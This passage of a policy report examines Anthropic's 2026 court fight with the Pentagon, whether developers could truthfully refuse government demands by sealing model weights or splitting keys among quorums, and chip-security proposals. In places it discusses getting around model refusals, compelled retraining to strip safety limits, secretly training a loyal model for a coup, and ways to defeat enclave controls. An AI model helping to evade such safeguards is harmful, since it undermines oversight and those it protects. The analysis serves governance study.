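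- Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He saw this as a demand for a role in approving operations, but Lin described it as an offer to make exceptions.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the designations were made under different laws. Challenges under one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other law applies only to the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged the designation made under it in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans.

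On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in her case, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It thought keeping judges out of military procurement during a war mattered more than the likely financial harm to one company. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic therefore could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still work with other federal agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

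The final rulings came a month apart. The table compares them, using the account of the D.C. Circuit's decision in the National Law Review.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
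| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it resulted from the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Had the Pentagon properly ruled out milder measures? | No | Yes, it could choose a "clean break" |

Lin held that § 3252 targets covert acts such as hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not such an act. She also ruled against Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that the ban had no basis in the statute. Her decision left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had never asked a court to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

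The rulings differ in large part because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that § 4713 doesn't require one.

On free speech, however, the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit thought this suggested that the criticism wasn't the reason for the exclusion. Lin thought officials had been willing to make a deal in private while punishing Anthropic in public, which supported her finding of retaliation.

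### Can training a model count as manipulating it?

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He reasoned that Anthropic uses training to stop Claude from performing certain tasks, so training affects how the product works, which he considered manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. In its later request for a rehearing, Anthropic quoted him as defining "manipulate" as to "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the supplier means any harm.

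According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contractual limits through training, he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

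Anthropic's technical evidence could not fully address this concern. The company had shown that it couldn't interfere with Claude after delivery, but the majority cared about the stage before delivery, when Anthropic's own brief said it could influence the model. Delivering a model that the developer can't change prevents remote interference, but it also preserves any restrictions the developer trained into it.

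A developer might build limits into a model so that they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but under the majority's reading, those limits can justify excluding the model. The ruling only let the Pentagon stop using Claude and keep it out of its contractors' defence work. It gave the Pentagon no power to make Anthropic remove the limits.

The decision could affect many other suppliers. The National Law Review suggests that the government could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it can send updates that change how a program works. The statute still requires officials to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the D.C. Circuit gave them considerable freedom on both findings.

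### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was sceptical of the Pentagon's case at the hearing in May. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In her dissent, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only acts such as deliberate deception or subversion, because the phrase comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously adding functions. She thought the majority's reading made the statute's references to hostile conduct largely pointless. She wrote that Congress had been concerned about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's approach, a contractor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being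 labelled a national security threat.

The majority's best argument is that the two statutes use different words. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in one but "any person" and "manipulate" in the other, which suggests that it wanted the second to apply more broadly. But the majority's definition could cover every AI developer, since they all train their models to do some things and avoid others. Whether a model was acceptable or a supply-chain risk would then depend mainly on the defense secretary's judgment of the danger.

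### The dispute since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also objected that the majority had treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures as harmless.

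The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision.

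The exclusion has not crippled Anthropic. The company had warned in court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on a CNBC interview with Michael. The original threat may still have been serious, because Lin had blocked the broadest measures within a month. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have found it much harder to refuse.

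That interview, on 20 November, showed no sign of a settlement. Michael said Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and managing battlefield operations, a broader description of the limits than the two prohibitions recorded in Lin's ruling.

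## Which demands could a developer truthfully say it cannot meet?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon never tested the reply "we cannot", but we can still work out when it would be true. The table considers each of the six demands under each of the three ways of controlling the keys. It assumes that the enclaves work, that no plaintext copy survives outside them, and that under quorum control the developer's staff are too few to approve anything alone. The results are inferred from how the controls work, and no court has tested them.

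| Demand | Administrator-controlled | Quorum-controlled | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hand over a readable copy | Can comply | Cannot comply alone | Cannot comply |
| (b) Run the model without usage limits | Can comply | Can drop contract terms and outside filters; needs the quorum to change approved software | Can drop contract terms and outside filters only |
| (c) Retrain or alter the model | Can comply | Cannot alter this model alone; can train another | Cannot alter this model; can train another |
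| (d) Sign software or change a policy | Can comply | Cannot comply alone | Cannot comply |
| (e) Keep a service running | Can comply | Can comply, unless the quorum must approve each restart | Can comply until the approved devices wear out |
| (f) Switch off or delete the model | Can comply | Can switch off its own machines; may need other holders to destroy every key | Can switch off and destroy its own machines |

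An administrator-controlled developer can meet every demand, so it can never truthfully say "we cannot".

### Copies and signatures

Sealing helps most against demand (a), for a readable copy of the weights, because making one would take a key or permission that no longer exists. A developer can truthfully say it cannot meet this demand only if it can also refuse demand (d), to sign a new program, since that program could copy out the weights.

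The claim also has to be narrow. A developer may be telling the truth when it says it cannot produce a readable copy of a particular model, but it could almost certainly provide a similar one.

A government that wants to inspect a model may not need a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the non-profit OpenMined and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions in the same enclave. Anthropic couldn't see the questions, the institute couldn't see the weights, and either side could refuse a computation. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

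OpenMined would have to scale up the setup for the largest frontier models. Even so, a developer that can't hand over its weights could offer a test like this instead. That might satisfy a regulator, but not an agency that wants the model for its own operations.

### Unrestricted service

Sealing the weights does little against demand (b), because a sealed model still answers requests, and the developer doesn't need a key to the weights to drop its contract terms and external filters.

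A government may not want the weights at all. The research behind *Soft Nationalization* concluded early on that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Pentagon's demand to be allowed all lawful uses fits that description.

The only demand the developer can truthfully refuse is one to remove limits that it has built into the sealed software or trained into the model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, imagines how a government might respond. In its fictional dispute, the Pentagon wins access to the latest Claude model without the contested terms. Claude then refuses some military requests because of its training, so the Pentagon demands a retrained version. In this story, a successful demand for (b) leads directly to (c).

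Officials might also find wording that gets past the model's refusals. A developer that had sealed the weights couldn't retrain the model to fix this, so the model's built-in limits would probably weaken as people learned how to get around them.

### Retraining

A developer with a sealed model can truthfully say that it can't alter that model, but it could still train another as long as it has the data, code, staff and computers. This might cost far less than the first training run, because developers usually add refusals late in training. A developer that had kept an earlier, unlocked version could start from there and repeat only the final stages.

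Officials have considered this kind of demand. During the February dispute, a defence official told Axios that the government might try to force Anthropic to adapt its model, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*.

In jhallard's story, Anthropic objects that nobody can specify the product the Pentagon wants, because researchers don't fully understand how safety training affects a model's abilities. That might be a good argument about quality or cost, but it is a weak argument that Anthropic can't build the product, because the company had already adjusted refusals for Claude Gov.

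A government would find it harder to compel good work. jhallard argues that much of what keeps a developer at the frontier is unwritten knowledge, which officials can't seize, and that the researchers who have it can easily move to a competitor. In jhallard's thought experiment, retraining the model takes twice as long as usual and several senior researchers leave. The scenario shows how resistance might work, not how likely it is.

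The protection may not last either. jhallard expects developers to automate more of their research, which would leave a small group of executives in charge of work that once needed hundreds of willing employees. Governments have more experience putting pressure on executives than on employees.

### Continuing and stopping

Demand (e) requires a developer to keep a service running, and hardware controls don't usually make that impossible. A developer that wants to withdraw its model has to decide to stop the service, and a court would see that as a refusal.

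The answer could change if every use of the model needed another party's agreement, an arrangement that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls shared model governance. In one version, model splitting, each party holds a different part of the weights, so a developer with only one part could truthfully say that it can't run the model alone. The other parties could then stop the service for every customer. The paper described using enclaves for shared governance as still hypothetical.

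Demand (f), to switch the model off, is normally easy to meet if the developer owns the machines, but not once the model runs on a customer's closed system. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has no "kill switch" for the Pentagon's Claude models. Anthropic lacks one because of where the models run, and would lack one even if the weights were unencrypted.

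The June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals involved a different kind of inability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The company still had to obey, and its inability to carry out the narrow order made the shutdown much wider. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) attributes the problem to Anthropic's "then-current access control measures", which suggests that with better identity checks the company could have met the order as written.

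### Three of five key holders in one country

Under quorum control, the answer also depends on where the holders live. Suppose a developer is based in country A, and three of five holders must approve every release of the key and every change to the rules. Three holders live in A, one in B and one in C.

Under this rule, unlocking the weights takes three holders, and so does blocking their use. Country A can pressure three, so it can do either. If it also forbids them to discuss the order, the holders in B and C may never find out unless the system notifies every holder of each request.

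The developer now replaces one holder in country A with someone in country D. The table shows the effect, and what happens if all the foreign holders live in the same country.

| Where the holders live | Can A unlock alone? | Can A block alone? | Can another country do either alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in A, one in B, one in C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two in A, one each in B, C and D | No | No | No |
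| Two in A, three in B | No | No | B can do both |

Moving one holder to D is an improvement because A then needs help from someone outside its territory. But A needs only one such person, and it could ask a friendly government to issue an order, or bribe or deceive one of the three foreign holders. The request would still be harder to keep secret, because at least one person abroad would have to approve it.

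The move also takes away A's ability to block, which could matter if the model turned out to be dangerous. If the data centres are in A, the government can still cut off their electricity. The foreign holders could approve a restart, but they would need approved machines elsewhere to run the model.

Country A can also put pressure on the developer's officers. A court could order the chief executive to tell the holder in D to approve the request, and fine or jail the executive for refusing. If the holder works for the developer, or if the developer can replace holders at will, the executive may well be able to comply, and moving the holder to D would have achieved very little. To prevent this, the holder would need a separate employer, and the developer would have to be unable to change the list of holders without the quorum's approval. Even then, A may be able to pressure a holder who has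 family or property in A or needs to travel there.

Export law could undo part of the change. According to Rozenshtein, the US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. He considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls. The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. By extension, a government might forbid a developer to give foreigners a share of control over the key, or to act on their approvals. In the example, A still couldn't unlock the weights, but it would regain the power to block, because the developer could lawfully use only two holders, one fewer than it needs.

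Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement between governments. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If technically feasible, the United States and eight other founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the countries would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. Six countries could therefore decrypt the weights, and four could block decryption. The United States could do neither alone, and it couldn't decrypt the weights even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

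The proposal is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, although half the data centres would be in the US. Leaders of every founding country would also have kill switches for the data centres, because splitting the encryption key doesn't stop a country from using a model that is already running. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

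### Ways around the lock

A government doesn't have to go through the key holders if it can find another way in.

**Plaintext copies** are the simplest way for a government to get the model. If it obtains one forgotten, unencrypted checkpoint, it can run and retrain the model wherever the key holders live.

The update signer matters if the key-release policy accepts any program with a valid signature. If a single engineer in country A signs the updates, that country's government can demand a signature from that engineer. Moving a key holder to country D doesn't prevent this unless signing an update requires the same quorum.

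**The cloud host** can release the key if it runs the KMS, but otherwise it can hand over only the encrypted file.

The chip vendor could sign weaker firmware or help forge an attestation, and a forgery would get past even a sealed system's fixed policy. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so having key holders abroad doesn't put the root of trust beyond the US government's reach.

A government that **possesses the machines** may not need the key. If soldiers or police seize a running service, they can send it requests and read the answers. In a sealed system, the approved machines may even restart normally after the seizure if the KMS was seized too or keeps releasing the key. The government would also have plenty of time to try the cheap physical attacks that chip makers don't promise to prevent.

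One defence is to make each enclave obtain fresh approval from outside the country every few hours, and erase the key if none arrives. This would limit how long a seized service stayed useful, provided physical attacks took longer than the approval lasted. But a network fault could also shut down the legitimate service, and so could whoever gives the approval.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of data centres whose security against insiders another party can verify. Fewer sites are easier to guard and inspect, but a government would need to seize fewer buildings. The paper also warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

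Better hardware would close some of these routes. Gekker and colleagues write that even the most advanced enclaves depend on dozens of components, and that a failure in any one can expose the weights. They propose a "secure weight module", a purpose-built device that would store the weights and do all the calculations itself. It would have no operating system and offer only a few functions, such as running the model. If those functions didn't include training or export, someone who seized the module couldn't use them to read the weights or retrain the model. They could still run the model, and the module's manufacturer would become another company for a government to approach. Gekker and colleagues say that keeping weights in secure hardware is not a complete solution.

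### When delay or visibility is enough

Even if a control can't prevent access, it may delay it, make it visible or require more people to agree.

Delay helps if something useful can happen in the meantime. For example, a quorum that takes a week to assemble could keep the weights locked until a judge decides whether to suspend the order, which is especially useful for demand (a).

A model also loses value over time. In jhallard's story, the first model the Pentagon obtains falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter and may be behind freely available models within a year. A three-month delay would therefore matter a great deal to an agency that needs the best model, perhaps for cyber operations, but less to one that wants a reliable system for routine work. jhallard accepts that some military uses don't need the newest model. The government can also use the delay to prepare a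 stronger order or ask the legislature for new powers.

Visibility helps most when officials want to act secretly. If a key holder abroad sees every request, or an outside auditor sees every change to the policy, they can alert a court, a legislator or a journalist, provided they are free to talk about what they saw. Visibility helps much less when a government acts openly, as the Trump administration did when it announced its measures against Anthropic.

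Requiring more people to agree protects against one frightened or corrupt administrator. Each additional person can ask for legal advice, refuse or resign. A government with enough time can still approach them one by one, so compliance is harder but still possible. A developer in this position should say "We need the approval of two people we don't control" rather than "We cannot." A court can check that claim and ask what the developer has done to obtain their approval.

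Prevention is the most valuable of these protections because it doesn't depend on anyone's courage or on what happens during a delay. It is also the narrowest. In the table of demands, only the sealed system provides it, and only for (a), (d) and changes to the existing model. A developer that uses the sealed system gives up safety fixes and the chance to recover a lost key.

### The argument over technical inability

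If a developer gave up its own access before any dispute, it would have a technical basis for refusing officials' demands, because it could not give them access. Officials would also have less reason to threaten an engineer or executive who cannot open the system, since the threat would not get them in. This could protect the staff as well as the weights.

Hardware controls can also make a developer's promise more believable. Gekker and colleagues argue that confidential computing lets companies "credibly commit to strong security" through controls that others can verify. Their argument is about security practices in the AI industry, and this report extends it to a developer's promise not to give its weights to a government.

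Other proposals would restrain developers by denying them readable copies of their own models' weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but they couldn't release or transfer it without a key from a central or multilateral body. The developer could truthfully say from the start that it has no readable copy, but the body with the keys could still release one.

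None of these works argues that a private company should seal its weights so that it can refuse its own government. Forethought comes closest to defending a lock that would keep out a powerful government, but that lock would belong to a group of states.

One objection is that a developer's inability to comply is usually reversible. A quorum can approve new software, and a developer that has sealed one model can train another. A government can also order the developer not to seal the next one. This is a strong objection to a general claim that a developer can't help, but a weaker one to a claim about one existing model, because training another takes time and money.

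Another objection is democratic. Wildeford argues in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the military's authority over how it uses its tools is fundamental to civilian control of the armed forces. If every contractor could veto particular uses on moral grounds, company boards would help shape military doctrine. Wildeford also thinks this principle has limits, because some uses are technically unreliable whatever the contract allows, and considers the Pentagon's reaction disproportionate.

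Sealing could make this problem worse, because nobody can change a sealed system, whereas officials can renegotiate a contract. But a developer that refuses to hand over a readable copy isn't dictating how the military uses the tools it already has. The objection therefore applies more to limits sealed inside the model than to keeping the weights secret.

A government can still punish a developer that truthfully can't comply. Before the ultimatum to Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official said the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Rozenshtein argued at the time that Defense Secretary Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat could be enough to change the company's behaviour. Inability may be a defence to contempt, but it doesn't oblige an agency to keep buying from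 the company. Officials may also see little difference between a developer that refuses and one that deliberately made itself unable to comply.

Finally, a competitor may supply what the developer won't. Rozenshtein reported in February that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. If their models are nearly as good, sealing a model does little to hinder the government, and the developer loses the contract without preventing the use it objected to. jhallard adds that a government could direct chips and money to a willing developer with a weaker model, although it couldn't transfer the leading developer's unwritten knowledge.

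This objection is weaker if one developer is far ahead or if several seal their models. The refusal would then deny the government something it couldn't easily get elsewhere, but would also give it more reason to seize the machines, pressure the chip vendor or order a new training run.

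## Who should hold the keys?

Sealing a model or sharing its keys can sometimes let a company truthfully say that it can't comply with a demand for access, but someone still has to decide who may use, repair and switch off the model. People who want to limit state access mostly fear what officials could do with a powerful model, while their opponents fear a company that no elected government can overrule.

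### The case for limiting the state

The most serious concern is that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, because soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working. If AI systems could do those jobs, plotters would need help from far fewer people. With a readable copy of the weights, they could secretly train a model to be loyal to them.

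Davidson and colleagues worry about the leaders of AI companies as well as heads of state and generals. Their argument therefore supports preventing any single person or office from controlling the weights, and it doesn't justify leaving a developer in sole charge.

Unlawful orders are a more ordinary concern. Courts can reverse most government decisions, but they can't undo the copying of a model's weights. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic almost four weeks after the government announced them, which would have been long enough to copy a model.

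Foreign governments are another reason to limit state access. Once a developer has a procedure for opening its model to one state, other states can demand that it use the procedure for them. A defender of state access could reply that a company can leave a foreign market, and that its home government can forbid it to comply with foreign orders. This reply is fair for a company with few assets abroad, but weaker for a developer with data centres and staff in several countries.

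### The case for the elected government

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs a public chain of command. He thinks company executives and non-profit boards should not control something comparable to nuclear weapons. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's board.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that competition pushes companies to release products quickly, perhaps before testing them properly for safety, while public bodies are freer of commercial incentives. But they also warn that badly designed controls could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that AI could strengthen autocratic regimes.

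The case for state control is stronger in an emergency. Suppose a model is helping to defend hospitals from a cyberattack and its developer decides to withdraw it, or a flaw in the model is causing harm and only retraining will fix it. Officials would have good reason to object if a private company could refuse to act or had made repair impossible.

The best reply is that most emergencies call for using a model or stopping it, and neither requires a readable copy of its weights. Emergency repair is a harder case, because key holders in a quorum can stay on call and approve a fix within hours, while the owner of a sealed model can only shut it down. Shutting it down may be dangerous if a hospital or an army depends on it.

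It also matters which part of the government is asking. An order made under a specific law and reviewed beforehand by a judge has a much stronger claim to obedience than a minister's ultimatum. The Pentagon's demand in its dispute with Anthropic was closer to an ultimatum. Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to accept all lawful uses, so refusing did not defy a decision by Congress.

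### Four possible custodians

The table compares four arrangements for holding the keys. In each, the custodian is assumed to also control software updates and the key-release policy, because control of either is enough to open the weights.

| | Developer alone | State alone | Domestic quorum | International quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | State access without the company's knowledge | A company's veto over public policy | Either the developer or the executive acting alone | Any one country opening the weights alone |
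| What it makes possible | Misuse by executives; quiet compliance under pressure | Secret use or retraining by officials | Deadlock; capture through appointments | Vetoes by rival states |
| Who authorises use | Company managers | Officials | The developer, within rules the quorum sets | An operator, within rules the members set |
| Who authorises repair | Company managers | Officials | The required number of holders | The required share of members |
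| Who can shut it down | The developer | The state | Any holder, if the rules allow it | Any member, if the rules allow it; the host country, by cutting the power |
| Who can check | Only people the developer admits | Courts and legislators, if officials let them in | Every holder | Every member |

Leaving the keys with **the developer alone** is close to the usual arrangement today. It is fast, and the people who understand the model best can repair it. But the public has to trust a few executives to resist temptation and pressure. Outside auditors help only if the company lets them see the logs and can't replace them when it dislikes their findings.

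**State custody** removes the company's veto and gives officials every power over the model. Supporters can point out that states already keep nuclear weapons and intelligence files under strict internal rules. Those rules depend on people in the chain of command who might refuse an illegal order, and Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could make such people unnecessary. Secrecy would increase the risk of abuse, because a judge can't review a retraining run that nobody has reported.

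**A domestic quorum** is meant to keep the state's authority while dividing it. One version might have five holders: the developer, a defence agency, an officer who answers to a court, an auditor appointed by the legislature, and an independent technical body. Any one of them could stop the model, but approving a repair or releasing the key would take three. The defence agency would then need two others to agree, so intimidating the developer would not be enough.

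This works only if the holders are independent of one another. If the president appoints and can dismiss three of them, the state effectively has custody of the keys. A government could also gradually fill the posts with loyal people, although that takes time and the public can usually see it happening.

Few judges could assess whether a software update is safe, so a court's officer should probably check legal authority and leave the technical review to another holder. Court review need not always delay urgent action. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent surveillance warrant at once, and a judge reviews it within three working days. The same procedure could work for emergency use of a model, because a judge could end the use later, but it would not work for releasing a readable copy.

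**An international quorum** offers the strongest protection against compelled access by any one government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a strategic reason to share control among countries. A state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. A lasting say over how others use AI could reduce that pressure.

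Shared control is weakest when a security flaw needs fixing. If every member has to approve the fix, a member that is secretly exploiting the flaw can block it. Explaining the fix to the members also tells all of them about the flaw. Requiring fewer approvals, such as the two-thirds of nine countries in Forethought's proposal, makes blocking harder but doesn't prevent this disclosure.

Of the four options, a domestic quorum with independent members seems the most defensible for releasing or altering weights. It allows lawful state action and lets someone outside both the company and the executive branch object. An international quorum would add protection when the whole national government is the danger, but it would require trust that few states now have in each other.

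### The same hardware can serve the state

A chip that can prove to a developer which software it runs can also prove it to a regulator. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in chips or related equipment that help an outside party check or restrict how people use the chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of these mechanisms might need only software updates, because existing chips already have features such as enclaves. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes several of the same ideas.

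| Mechanism | How it works | What a state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A server times a signed reply from the chip | Check that an exported chip is not in a forbidden country |
| Bandwidth limits | Only a set number of chips can exchange data at high speed | Stop a buyer from combining chips to train a frontier model |
| Offline licensing | The chip uses up a licence as it works, then slows or stops | Cut off a user by refusing a new licence |
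| Verifiable reporting | The hardware signs measurements, such as the amount of computing in a training run | Check a developer's claims without seeing the weights |

Location verification relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes "landmark servers" at known places that send a signal to the chip and wait for its authenticated reply. The calculation is:

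maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. However, the chip's identity key has to stay secret, because a smuggler who extracted it could put a computer near the server to answer in the chip's place.

A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and could enforce rules. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to write the rules.

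*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the devices accept new firmware or rules only if all or a large fraction of the parties to an agreement have signed the update. This applies quorum control to the chip instead of the weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that rival states may have no inspector they all trust with a detailed view of their AI programmes, so the design relies on open-source hardware that reveals only the agreed facts.

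FlexHEG remains a proposal, and its early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Some rules may never be suitable for a chip to enforce, because a chip can count calculations but can't readily tell whether someone asking for chemistry advice is a student or a poisoner.

None of these mechanisms has to reveal a model's weights to the state, but licensing could still put heavy pressure on a developer that had sealed its model. Officials who couldn't obtain the key could refuse to renew the chips' licences until the developer trained a model they preferred. They could also shut down the sealed model without the developer's help.

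*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests gentler enforcement. Chips would check in periodically, and a missed check-in would restrict what they could do without switching them off at once. Regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, would verify compliance so that rich countries would not run the whole system. Older chips without these features would stay in use for years, leaving a large gap in coverage at first.

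### What Congress is close to requiring

The Chip Security Act is the most advanced attempt to turn one of these ideas into law. Its sponsors introduced it in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of American AI chips. That version would have required companies to report credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with.

In June, Huizenga offered a longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips. A signal to a landmark server would qualify, but regular inspections or a reliable company's statement that all its chips are accounted for would also be enough.

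To enforce the rule, Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and demand information from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips. Breaking the rule would violate US export-control law. Updates would come through regulation. Officials would review the mechanisms after two years and then annually for three more, and could require better ones within two years of a review. Commerce could waive the requirements on competitiveness and national security grounds, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

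Huizenga's text does not direct officials to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on use outside a permitted area) or any physical change to chips for location checks. Nor does it direct them to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Strictly read, these clauses limit what the Act orders but do not expressly ban these measures. They still mean the Act would give the government no new power over a developer's American data centres.

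In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass it.

Industry resistance had weakened by then. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November, the company announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location for government audits.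 The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers this week*.

Foster wants to go further than location checks, which would let officials detect that a chip had gone missing. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027. Officials could use these licences to disable a missing chip.

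### The lesson of the Clipper chip

Critics of state-held controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to keep a copy so that police with legal authority could listen in. It split each copy between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, so neither could decrypt a call alone.

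In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the system. Each call carried a data field that let police identify the chip and recover its key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove the field was genuine. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. The call would stay encrypted, and the police could not read it. Few people bought the device, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

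Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that built-in government access creates a single point of failure for hostile actors to attack and destroys customers' trust. He applies the same reasoning to kill switches in GPUs. Trust is already a problem for exporters. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, so its argument deserves some caution.

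CNAS replies that Clipper was badly designed and that security hardware can serve its users. Its main example is Apple's Secure Enclave, which keeps unapproved operating systems off a device and helps deter theft. The example is less reassuring than CNAS suggests, because when a phone accepts only Apple's software, whoever holds Apple's signing key has great power over the phone. The FBI wanted Apple to use that power in 2016.

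The Clipper comparison fits some proposals better than others. It closely fits a government store of keys to model weights, since one break-in could expose the most valuable models in the country. It fits a licensing system fairly well, because an attacker could steal the licensing key and issue licences to smugglers, or disrupt the service and eventually stop legitimate chips. A location check is much less like Clipper, because it gives nobody a way to read data or stop a chip. Clipper is also relevant to quorums. Its keys were to be split between two agencies, but both answered to the president, so the split did little to restrain the government.

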